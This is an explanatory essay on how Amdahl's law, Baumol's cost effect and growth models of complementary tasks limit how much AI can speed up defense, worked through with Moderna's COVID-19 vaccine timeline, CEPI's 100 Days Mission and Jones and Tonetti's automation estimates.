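# Amdahl's law and Baumol effects as limits on AI-accelerated defense

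## The argument and the terms it uses

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, and the Baumol effect, from economics, both apply to processes in which some parts improve quickly and others hardly at all. According to Amdahl's law, the parts that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can go. The Baumol effect is the tendency of work that does not become more productive to take a growing share of spending, as its cost rises with general wages. Both affect how much artificial intelligence can do for defense, which here means preparing to protect against pandemics, cyberattacks, broken cryptography or an armed enemy. AI can make analysis and design very cheap, but protection also requires trials, factories, laws and people to install things.

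A vaccine against a new virus shows the difficulty. Someone has to detect the virus, then design a vaccine, test it, approve it, make it, distribute it and inject it into willing people. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that twelve months pass between the decision to obtain the vaccine and the first injection outside a trial, and that design takes two of those months. An AI system that produces the design in an afternoon, at no cost, brings the first injection forward to month ten. A system that produces it in a minute saves only a few more hours.

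A slow step is one that AI does not, or does not yet, make much faster. The bottleneck is the step that limits the pace at a given moment, and it changes as steps speed up. Once design is quick, the trial may hold everything up, and once the trial is quick, filling vials may do so. Some steps can overlap. For example, a manufacturer can fit out a plant while the trial is still running. The shortest possible duration is therefore set by the sequence of steps that must happen one after another and takes the longest in total, which engineers call the critical path. Saving time on steps outside the critical path does not bring the delivery date forward.

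Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. Protection requires every step in the chain.
2. AI speeds up some of the steps far more than others.
3. So the steps that AI speeds up least come to set the speed of the whole.

If every step is necessary, the steps are complementary tasks, meaning that more of one cannot make up for too little of another. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange makes much the same point about scientific software in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. Moulange writes that "the tool isn't the defence" and complains that papers announce that a new AI tool will speed up vaccine development when nobody has checked whether vaccine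 developers need it, have heard of it, or can fit it into their work in less than a month.

The assumption that every step is necessary has exceptions. A government with a stockpile of respirators made them before it detected the threat, so it has fewer steps left to complete. The assumption that AI speeds up some steps more than others is even less secure, and most of the serious disagreement is about it, because it describes the present and could stop being true.

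AI can still be valuable to defenders under this limit, because getting a vaccine two months sooner matters a great deal in a pandemic. If design had taken eleven of the twelve months, making it instantaneous would deliver the vaccine in one month. The gain depends on how much of the original time goes to steps that AI does not speed up, which has to be measured.

### Two papers from 1967

Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, was responding to a decade of claims that the single computer had reached its limits and that progress would come from joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967) pointed to "housekeeping", the work of managing data as opposed to calculating with it, which had made up about 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs for around ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be inherently sequential, so adding processors would not speed it up. Amdahl thought a special-purpose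 machine might halve the burden but was unlikely to cut it to a third. That limited overall speed to five to seven times the sequential processing rate, and effort spent on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly the same factor. The paper contains no equations; the formula that bears Amdahl's name came later. Applying the same reasoning to vaccines or software patches requires a measured share of sequential work, like Amdahl's 40 percent.

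William Baumol wrote *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) to explain why American cities were running out of money. He divided economic activity into two kinds. In manufacturing and similar work, innovation, capital and large scale raise output per hour year after year. In teaching, live performance and many municipal services, the labor is more or less the product, and output per hour rises only occasionally. Wages in the two sectors nevertheless move together in the long run, because workers can change jobs. If wages and productivity in manufacturing both rise by 2 percent a year, the cost of a manufactured article stays the same. A school whose teachers teach no more pupils than before must raise wages by 2 percent too, so its costs rise at that rate every year even though its staff are no less efficient.

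Baumol's 1967 paper uses the example of a horn quintet, whose half-hour piece takes two and a half hours of labor. The better-known string quartet comes from his work with William Bowen on the performing arts. New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes a passage from their book in which a 45-minute piece by Schubert still takes about three hours of labor. Baumol called the division a matter of degree and warned against making too much of it. Air travel had made the visiting lecturer more productive, and the mass media had created close substitutes for the concert hall. In a defensive programme, the players' counterparts are people such as the nurse who gives the injection and the electrician who wires an air cleaner into a school.

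### Time, throughput and cost

Discussions of AI and defense often conflate three questions: how soon the first protection arrives, how much arrives per month, and what it costs.

In the hypothetical vaccine example, the first injection comes in month ten if design takes no time. Suppose the country needs sixty million doses and its plants fill five million a month. The last person in the queue then waits another year. A second set of plants would cut that wait by six months but would not make the first injection any earlier.

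The wait for a first dose is an example of lead time, the time from the decision to obtain a protection until the first of it is in use. Amdahl's law applies to lead time because the durations of sequential steps add up, so removing one step still leaves the sum of the others.

Throughput, the number of units a process finishes per month, is instead limited by the step with the lowest capacity, however fast the other steps are. Amdahl also used the word, but for a machine that runs one job at a time, so halving the time per job doubles the number of jobs per hour. A vaccine programme processes millions of doses in parallel, so finishing each dose sooner does not necessarily mean finishing more doses per month. The closest concept in economics is the weak link, an essential task whose low output limits the total. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects weak links to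 delay the large gains from AI until machines can do the vast majority of these tasks. How much a weak link limits output depends on how easily other tasks can substitute for it, which growth models represent with a number.

Baumol's argument is about cost. Once design is free, the whole budget goes to testing, making and delivering, simply by arithmetic. Baumol adds that an hour of this remaining work becomes more expensive as the rest of the economy gets richer.

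A programme may be cheap but late, or prompt but far too small. It is easier to buy a second filling line than a faster immune response, and extra money doesn't help where time is the only shortage. The title of DeMuth (2026), *Time, not capital, is the constraint on the defense industrial base*, makes this distinction for weapons manufacturing. For the people at risk, lead time and throughput both affect the exposure window, which is the time from when an attack becomes possible to when protection against it is in place.

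### Four kinds of slow step

What could shorten a slow step depends on why it is slow. Amodei lists five factors that limit or complement intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, constraints from humans, and physical law. For defensive programmes, it is more useful to group slow steps by remedy. This gives four kinds: steps limited by nature, by physical capacity, by rules, and by human decisions or habits.

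Some delays are natural, such as the weeks the body takes to mount an immune response after an injection. As Amodei notes, cells and animals run at their own speed, and experiments often have to be done in sequence because each builds on the result of the last. More money or an official order can't shorten such a step, and at best someone finds a method that avoids it.

Physical capacity means factories, laboratories, test ranges, ships, and trained workers. In a 2026 memo excerpted in the oliviahelens newsletter, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that shortages of manufacturing and infrastructure hold back biological defense more than shortages of information do. Money can speed up steps limited by physical capacity, but someone has to spend it long before the need is clear.

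Rules include approval procedures, technical standards and government purchasing regulations. A legislature can in principle change a rule in a day, but lawmaking is slow and the rule usually protects somebody, as drug approval protects patients from a harmful vaccine. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that early policy actions on AI were at least a year out of step with the technology. In the foreword to a collection of project proposals, the Institute for Progress expects government procurement to delay the adoption of critical software that AI has rewritten to be safer. It adds that officials could deal with this now, before the software exists.

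Other steps are held up by human decisions rather than by physical limits or a shortage of equipment. *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), a blog post by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is built around security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the attacker's problems are all technical, whereas "all defensive problems are political problems." *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) relays the post's examples: a defender has to get the budget to replace an old server, agree on an hour when the system can go down for patching, and persuade a colleague to approve a firewall change that might break something. The maxim overstates the case, since finding and repairing a flaw is technical work too, but it describes well what remains once a patch exists. Armed forces face a similar problem. Jake Steckler's *Confronting the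 Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) uses autonomous drones as its case and counts eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon's call for rapid adoption of AI and its actual use.

Several kinds of constraint usually limit a real step at once. A clinical trial has to wait for immune responses, find staff and sites, satisfy a regulator, and recruit willing volunteers. Amodei, a former biologist, distinguishes the time an experiment on humans inherently takes from the paperwork around it, much of which he considers unnecessary. Any estimate of how much AI could speed up trials needs a similar distinction, because the paperwork might shrink to days while the biological processes take as long as before.

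### The argument in current use, and the main reply

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, made the military case in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, written soon after the release of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1. Lavelle describes weapons development as a cycle in which battlefield observations prompt ideas, research establishes the science, engineers build prototypes, testers try them, and factories produce them for the troops. Today skilled human intelligence is the scarcest input at every stage. Once machines supply it in abundance, the scarce inputs become laboratories, manufacturing lines, test ranges and the networks that gather combat data, because an AI system can draft a plan quickly but cannot by itself assemble parts or measure real-world conditions.

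Lavelle therefore recommends that the Pentagon place steady orders for cheap, short-lived weapons, so that industry has a reason to keep flexible plants. It should also build up drone production before the software that flies the drones is good enough, and connect every platform to satellites so that data from a two-hour flight reach a data center within seconds. This advice fits the argument better than the essay's opening claim that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) could cut the time military innovation takes from decades to weeks. That would be possible only if factories and test ranges had sped up as well. Lavelle gives no timings for any stage, so the essay makes the shift in scarcity plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

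An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, similarly argues that staying ahead of AI-designed biological threats requires rapid manufacturing, emergency approvals and supply-chain coordination, as well as AI systems that can design drugs.

The main reply is that AI will speed up the slow steps too. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but he expects intelligence to then find ways around them, such as laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, instruments that collect the missing data, and a better system of clinical trials. Good design can also make later steps easier. For example, a vaccine that needs no freezer is easier to distribute. Government bodies are already working along these lines in cybersecurity. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint effort by Britain's AI Security Institute and the NCSC,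 looks at how AI could help harden systems and detect threats faster, and the NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme to build AI agents for detection, analysis and response. The Institute for Progress thinks defenders could automate quickly in parts of cybersecurity, but expects biological defenses such as germ-killing ultraviolet light and flexible vaccine platforms to spread slowly compared with the worst pandemics.

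In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Amodei's essay but expected slower progress, because he considered human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints more binding than Amodei did. Amdahl had touched on the same problem in 1967. He granted that engineers had cleared one obstacle after another, but thought it was hard to foresee how they would clear the next, because "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks."

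Amodei and Cowen agree that slow steps exist but disagree about how long they will stay slow. For most of medicine and industry, that disagreement is about when the benefits will come. But defense has a deadline, because an attacker may be ready first. Removing a slow step with AI helps defense only if it happens within what the Institute for Progress calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability.

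## How steps left at their old speed cap the whole, shown on vaccines

Amdahl's law follows from adding up times. Take a process whose steps run one after another, and call its total duration 1. A share p of that time goes to steps that a new tool makes s times faster. The remaining share, 1 − p, goes to steps that the tool leaves alone. After the change, the second group still takes 1 − p and the first takes p/s. The speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

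speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), the limit for any tool that works on those steps alone.

| Share of the time sped up (p) | Speed-up when those steps run 10 times faster | Ceiling, 1/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 |

When p is small, a mediocre tool gives nearly all of the possible benefit. At p = 0.2, a tenfold improvement saves 18 percent of the total time and an infinite one saves 20 percent. At p = 0.9, a tenfold improvement gives only about half the maximum speedup, so a better tool still helps. The formula also comes close to the limit that Amdahl gave in words, "five to seven times". Halving the 40 percent that is housekeeping leaves 20 percent, which caps the speedup at 5 times, and cutting it to a third raises the cap to 7.5 times.

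### Moderna's 342 days

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how small p can be. The vaccine carries messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that the body's cells use as instructions for making a protein found on the virus's surface, so designing it largely meant choosing a genetic sequence. Chinese authorities released the virus's genome on January 11, 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on their sequence, according to *Moderna 2020 Shareholder Letter* (2021) by Stéphane Bancel, the company's chief executive.

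Most of the later dates come from the testimony of Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2021). Moderna (2020) announced the start of phase 3 on July 27, and the first batch left for the trial on February 24, according to another company release. Vaccine trials grow with each phase. Moderna's had 120 participants in phase 1, 600 in phase 2, and about 30,000 in phase 3, which compared the vaccine with a placebo.

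| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling the design | January 11–13 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making the first batch for human use | January 13–February 7 | 25 | 7.3% |
| Testing and shipping the batch | February 7–24 | 17 | 5.0% |
| From shipment to the first volunteer | February 24–March 16 | 21 | 6.1% |
| From the first volunteer to the start of phase 3 | March 16–July 27 | 133 | 38.9% |
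| From the start of phase 3 to the application | July 27–November 30 | 126 | 36.8% |
| Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | November 30–December 18 | 18 | 5.3% |

(Hoge's testimony counts 25 days from the release of the genome to the first batch. The dates give 27, and 25 is right only from January 13. Moderna's well-known figure of 63 days to the first volunteer also starts on the 13th.)

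Design took 2 of the 342 days, so p is about 0.006 and the ceiling is about 1.006. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have moved authorization from December 18 to December 16. If software had also instantly completed the FDA's entire review and all the work between shipment and the first volunteer, p would rise to 0.12 and the ceiling to 1.14, and authorization would have come in early November. The period from the first volunteer to the application would still have taken 259 days.

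### Starting the clock earlier

Moderna needed only two days because researchers had done most of the design work before the outbreak. Hoge testified that the company had been developing mRNA vaccines for coronaviruses since 2015 and had already chosen the spike protein as a target. It had also made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials in the two years before the virus appeared.

Counted from 2015, the same vaccine took about six years, five of them before the outbreak. If AI could have done all of that earlier work instantly, p would be about 0.84 and the ceiling a little over 6. This is surely too high, since those years included laboratory experiments, trials of other mRNA products and the construction of a factory. But the result depends heavily on the starting date. The low figure suits a new virus with familiar relatives and a vaccine technology ready to use. For a virus without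 such a history, AI could shorten a larger share of the total time, which is also longer.

Ordinary vaccine development is closer to the second case. The review *Nucleic acid-based therapy for coronavirus disease 2019* says that developing a vaccine takes about ten years, and that the Ebola vaccine took nearly five. If early research took four years out of ten (an invented split), p would be 0.4 and the ceiling 1.67, and instant research would deliver the vaccine in six years. Saving four years on a malaria or tuberculosis vaccine would be a very large benefit, but six years is still far too long for a pandemic that has already begun. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), which applies Amdahl's reasoning to work shared between people and AI, similarly argues that an AI agent might design the perfect drug candidate in seconds, but the clinical trials would still take years.

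### Overlapping steps and Operation Warp Speed

Amdahl's formula assumes that each step must wait for the one before it. Most large projects run some steps at the same time, so their duration depends only on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps.

Suppose trials take nine months and fitting out a factory takes eight. Done one after the other, they take seventeen months. If both start on the same day, they take nine, although neither is any faster. Amdahl's formula has no term for the time saved by overlapping steps.

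Overlap also changes how much time a faster step saves. In the example, cutting the factory's time from eight months to four saves nothing, because the trials still finish last. Halving the trials to four and a half months saves only one month, because the factory then finishes last. Anyone who uses Amdahl's formula on such a project has to measure p along the critical path, and measure it again whenever another chain becomes the longest.

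Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, relied heavily on overlapping the steps of development and manufacturing. The US health and defense departments led it together with private companies. According to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, its target was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine by January 2021. Hoge's testimony describes this overlap at Moderna. The company signed up the manufacturer Lonza in May 2020 and Catalent, which fills vials, in June. By late July, with federal support but no proof yet that the vaccine worked, it was modifying plants, buying supplies and training staff. Phase 3 started while phase 2 was still under way. A federal agency committed up to $483 million in April for development and manufacturing, and up to another $471.6 million in July for the late trials.

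By the end of December, thirteen days after authorization, Moderna had delivered 17.8 million doses. A company that waited for approval before preparing its production lines would have had none to deliver. The doses would have been worthless if phase 3 had failed, but a government can reasonably accept that risk when each month of delay means thousands more deaths.

The Institute for Progress credits Operation Warp Speed with a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than normal. Part of the credit belongs to the earlier coronavirus research, but even so the gain dwarfs anything that faster design could have added in 2020. In a study of the COVID-19 vaccines, CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) counts 37 innovations that saved time and traces them to prior knowledge, steps run in parallel, and collaboration. (CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations,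 funds vaccines against epidemic diseases.)

Throughput still limited supply even though production had started early. In February 2021, filling vials was one of the constraints, and Moderna was seeking permission to put up to 15 doses in a vial instead of 10. It expected to deliver its third hundred million doses to the US government by the end of July 2021, seven months after authorization.

### What the large trial waited for

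Phase 3 took 126 days from the first injection to the application. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) describes the steps involved. Each participant received two doses 28 days apart. A case of COVID-19 counted toward the main result only if it began at least 14 days after the second dose, so no case could count before day 42. The trial then had to wait for enough participants to fall ill, with the final analysis planned at 151 cases and earlier analyses at 53 and 106.

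The FDA also wanted half of the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose. It reasoned that side effects plausibly caused by a vaccine generally start within six weeks, and that a shorter period would leave too much doubt about whether protection lasts.

These requirements set a minimum. If Moderna had injected all 30,000 people on July 27, they would have had their second dose on August 24 and completed two months of follow-up on October 24, which is day 89. No amount of intelligence in planning the trial would have made that date any earlier. Enrollment actually ran until October, and Bancel writes that Moderna deliberately slowed it because too few volunteers came from minority groups. Moderna applied on November 30 with a median follow-up of seven weeks and sent the two-month data a week later.

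By then, infections were no longer the constraint. The trial had 95 cases by November 7, 90 of them in the placebo group, and 196 by November 21. In a smaller outbreak, or one that other measures had nearly contained, the wait for infections could have been far longer. Money can shorten that wait by paying for more participants, since a trial twice as large collects cases about twice as fast, but it can't shorten the 42 days.

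The 133 days before phase 3 look easier to shorten. Moderna had encouraging antibody results from its first eight volunteers on May 18, but phase 3 didn't begin until ten weeks later. Preparing a trial of 30,000 people at 99 sites takes a lot of paperwork and coordination, which AI might well speed up. The innovations that CEPI lists as having helped in 2020 include data analytics for setting up trials quickly and efforts to cut idle time between activities. We can't tell from the dates alone how many of the ten weeks were idle.

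### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic pathogen, a goal the G7 and G20 governments have endorsed. The COVID-19 vaccines in CEPI's study took between 326 and 706 days from the release of the genome. According to CEPI's *What will it take?*, if the first had taken 100 days, it would have arrived in April 2020, when the world had recorded just over 2 million cases, compared with almost 70 million by December.

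CEPI estimates that developers could reach 250 to 300 days by combining the best existing practices, while keeping a phase 3 trial in the sequence. Getting to 100 days requires a different sequence, in three stages.

| Stage | Days | What happens | What AI or modelling might shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | About 30 | Developers adapt a prototype vaccine to the new virus | Analysis of the virus, adaptation of the design | Making and checking the first batch |
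| Evidence | About 60 | A rapidly growing group of volunteers receives the vaccine | Trial set-up, data analysis, the choice of immune markers | Recruitment, dosing, the immune response |
| Filing | About 10 | Regulators decide on emergency use for the people at highest risk | Preparing and checking the application | Weighing benefit against risk |

CEPI proposes computer modelling to find immune markers and assess toxicity, and it mentions digital submission and review. Some of the other entries in the fourth column, such as AI adapting the design, are extrapolations from what AI does elsewhere.

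In the reaction stage, manufacturing limits speed more than design does. Moderna took 42 days to go from a settled sequence to a shipped batch, longer than the 30 days allotted. The PDA Letter, a magazine for drug manufacturers, reports an unpublished suggestion from Oxford researchers that could cut manufacturing time to 45 days for their type of vaccine, which uses a harmless virus as a carrier. In May 2023 CEPI invited proposals for faster methods.

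The evidence stage is too short for infections to accumulate, so regulators would authorize the vaccine for the people at highest risk once it had produced a good immune response, and developers would collect proof of actual protection during the rollout. On Moderna's schedule, waiting for the second dose and then two more weeks takes 42 of the 60 days, leaving 18 for recruitment and analysis. The FDA's two months of follow-up would not fit. CEPI therefore wants markers that predict protection sooner than the 14 to 21 days a full immune response usually takes to appear.

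Most of the time saved in the trial thus comes from accepting a different kind of evidence. CEPI acknowledges the danger and wants the approach used only if researchers and regulators have dealt with the main safety risks before a pandemic. AI could contribute a lot by helping to find a reliable early marker, which would take weeks off the critical path, whereas faster design takes off days. Researchers would still have to check the marker before the outbreak, against trials in which some vaccinated people became ill.

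If CEPI succeeded in speeding up everything else, the two days of design would make up 2 percent of the total instead of 0.6 percent. Removing the whole reaction stage, including manufacturing, would leave 70 days.

Progress toward the goal has been poor. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which monitors it, published its fifth implementation report in January 2026. The Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) summarises the report as finding that the target is not yet achievable in many areas and that investment is falling. IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0*, which covers treatments and diagnostic tests as well as vaccines, finds most candidates stuck at phase 1 and research funding down for most pathogens. IPPS also blames the closure of major US programmes for disrupting the supply of new products, though its press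 release notes growing manufacturing and regulatory capacity in Africa. Candidates would be expected to build up at phase 1 if design sped up and testing did not, but the funding cuts may explain the backlog just as well.

### Fewer failed trials

AI could also save time without speeding up any step, by sending fewer bad candidates into trials. Suppose a trial takes one year, one candidate in four succeeds, and a developer tests them one at a time. Success then takes four years on average. If better design raises the success rate to one in two, it takes two years. Amdahl's formula does not account for this saving because it treats the amount of slow work as fixed. For ordinary drug and vaccine development, trial success rates may therefore matter more than the speed of design.

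A lack of data limits AI-designed treatments. In *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) write that a therapeutic protein must bind to its target, be harmless to patients and be possible to manufacture at scale, and that most AI-generated candidates fail at least one of these tests. AI models learn from large public collections of viral and bacterial sequences, but data on toxicity, immune response and results in patients are scattered, proprietary or missing. Feldman and Feldman give no failure rates, and newer models may do better than those they described in July 2025. But much of the missing data can only come from laboratories and trials, so these slow steps also limit how quickly the designs improve.

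In an emergency, developers test several vaccine candidates at once, so higher success rates improve reliability more than speed. If four independent candidates each have a one-in-four chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 68 percent. If each has a one-in-two chance, it rises to 94 percent. Moderna's first design worked, with 94.1 percent efficacy in the final analysis, so better odds would not have brought that vaccine any sooner.

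### Gustafson's reply

The best-known answer to Amdahl came from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported results from a 1,024-processor machine running three programs, which simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work in these programs was serial, meaning it could not be split among processors. Amdahl's formula would limit the speed-up to about 110 to 200 times, but Gustafson and his colleagues measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times.

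They had made the problems bigger. Gustafson argued that hardly anyone outside academic research runs the same problem on ever larger machines. People with more computing power choose a finer grid or more time steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel work grows with the machine, while the serial work, such as loading the program, stays roughly the same.

Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how much more work gets done. Let p now be the share of the new, fast run that goes to the sped-up work. Without the speed-up that part would have taken s times as long, so the gain is:

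gain in work = (1 − p) + p × s

With p = 0.5 and s = 10, Gustafson's formula gives a gain of 5.5 and Amdahl's gives 1.82. The two results are compatible. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law How AI Scaling Laws Shape Computer Architecture* (Lu, 2026) shows that Gustafson's formula turns into Amdahl's once p is recalculated for the larger job. At the old speed, the sped-up work would take 91 percent of the larger job's time, and putting 0.91 into Amdahl's formula gives 5.5 again. Gustafson's law therefore does not let the original job finish sooner than Amdahl's law allows.

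For vaccines, the larger job is to prepare for many viruses instead of one. Before an outbreak, nobody is waiting for a first dose, so preparation is best measured by how many threats it covers. CEPI wants libraries of prototype vaccines against representative viruses from the families most likely to cause a pandemic. Developers could adapt a prototype when a related virus appears. Gavi's *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?* notes that earlier work on SARS and MERS served this purpose in 2020. With cheap AI design, a library could cover far more families than human researchers could alone.

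How much larger the library gets depends on whether the slow work grows with it. Some of the slow work on vaccines, like Gustafson's serial work, does not grow, because one trial network can serve many prototypes and safety data on mRNA as a technology apply to each new mRNA vaccine. But every prototype also needs its own batch, animal studies and volunteers. Suppose a programme spends half its time on design and half on testing each candidate, and AI makes design ten times faster. If a single round of testing could serve the whole library and still took half the time, the programme would produce ten times as many prototypes in the same period. (Gustafson's formula gives 5.5 because it also counts the testing, which has not grown.) If each candidate needs its own round and testing capacity stays the same, the programme produces only 1.82 times as many, the same figure that Amdahl's law gives.

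Real programmes fall in between, and the candidates delayed at phase 1 suggest that individual testing matters a lot. Funders can pay for more trial sites before an outbreak, while there is time to build them. A prototype that has been through early trials gives developers a known dose, a working manufacturing process and safety data as soon as a related virus appears, while a design that exists only as a computer file saves them about two days.

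## What growth models say about tasks that need one another

In Amdahl's formula, every step is indispensable, but in a large programme, and even more in a whole economy, people can often make up for part of a shortage. A clinic short of nurses can buy syringes that are quicker to use, and a city short of vaccine can hand out masks. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose nurses become 10 percent more expensive relative to equipment. At σ = 0.3, clinics that try to keep costs down end up with about 3 percent fewer nurses per unit of equipment. At σ = 0, they can't change the mix at all. Inputs with a σ below 1 are called complements.

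### The CES function

Growth models usually combine tasks with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For two tasks with outputs Y₁ and Y₂, total output Y is

Y = (a₁Y₁^r + a₂Y₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights a₁ and a₂ add up to 1 and express how important each task is. When σ is above 1, r is positive, and total output grows without limit if either task's output does. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so Y₁^r shrinks toward zero as Y₁ grows without limit. Only the second task's term then remains, and total output stays finite.

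In the table below, the two tasks have equal weights and each starts with an output of 1, so the total is also 1. The first task's output then rises while the second's stays the same.

| σ | Total when the first task's output is 10 | Total when it is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.33 | Unlimited |

At σ = 0.3, a tenfold increase already gives nearly all the benefit of an unlimited one. If the tasks in a programme complement each other this strongly, improving an AI system at a task it already does well adds little, and extending it to another task helps far more.

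### From the O-ring model to models of AI

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after record cold at launch made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle and leaky. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones on how the accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model. In Kremer's model, making a product takes many tasks, and a mistake in any of them lowers the value of the whole product, so the success rates multiply. If workers do nine tasks right 99 percent of the time and a tenth only half the time, 46 percent of the products come out sound. Perfecting the first nine raises that to 50 percent.

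The limit in Kremer's model exists because nobody can do a task better than perfectly. The CES function with σ below 1 sets a limit even when a task's output has no upper bound, as with lines of code or candidate vaccines. Later writers on AI have used the CES function.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017, final version 2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled AI as machines taking over a growing range of tasks from people. In their model, the tasks left to people can hold growth down however many others machines do, but growth can explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and new ideas. The model took the pace of automation as given and held machines' productivity at each task constant. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu (2024) instead let that productivity rise. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built on both models and added measurements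 from US industries.

### How much output grows when a task becomes free

Let s be the share of total spending that goes to the first task. In a competitive market, where firms pay each input what it adds to output, this share equals a₁(Y₁/Y)^r. The second task's share, a₂(Y₂/Y)^r, is then 1 − s. Now let AI do the first task in unlimited quantity at no cost. The first term of the CES function vanishes, and what remains inside the brackets is 1 − s times what was there before. Raising this to the power 1/r, which equals −σ/(1 − σ), gives the growth in total output:

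gain if other inputs stay where they are = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti use this formula. It leaves idle the people and machines that used to do the first task. If they can move to the second task and are as productive there as those already doing it, the second task's inputs rise from 1 − s to 1, and its output grows by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). Multiplying the two factors gives

gain if freed inputs move = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

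With half of all spending on the task that becomes free (s = 0.5), the results are:

| σ | Freed inputs stay idle | Freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

Amdahl's law is the first formula at σ = 0.5. When steps follow one another, their times add up. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the speeds at which each part would run alone, one job takes 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂, and its overall speed is 1 divided by that sum. Apart from a constant factor, this is the CES function with r = −1, which means σ = 0.5. At that value, the first formula becomes 1/(1 − s), Amdahl's ceiling, where s is a share of time. The match follows from adding the times of sequential steps, so it isn't evidence that σ is 0.5 in any real economy.

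A production line is an example of σ = 0, because its throughput depends only on its slowest station. Speeding up any other station doesn't raise throughput unless the workers there can help at the slowest one. Similarly, a nurse who spends half of every shift on forms can give twice as many injections if software fills in the forms, even though forms can't substitute for injections.

Whether inputs freed by automation can move to other tasks sometimes matters more than σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose machines did the tasks that now take 95 percent of all spending at no cost. At σ = 0.3, output would rise to 3.6 times its current level if the freed inputs stayed idle, and to 72 times if they could all move to the remaining 5 percent.

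### Measuring past automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either machines or people can do each task, and a firm uses whichever costs less. It switches a task to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain builds up afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti used official US data on output, capital and labor. The data cover private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017. Because no statistical agency records which tasks machines do, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By this estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business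 in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

Jones and Tonetti also had to assume that, on average, firms automate tasks with above-average labor costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as solving large systems of equations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Under these assumptions, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap was at least 3.2 points in every sector.

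They estimate that if machines had kept improving at the same rate after 1950, but firms had given them no new tasks, productivity growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. Productivity growth here means the growth in output that more capital and labor can't explain. It was actually 1.2 percent a year, and about 1.0 percentage point of that would have disappeared. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds very little, because the tasks left to people limit total output. In a vaccine programme, the equivalent would be design software that keeps improving with no change in how people run trials or fill vials.

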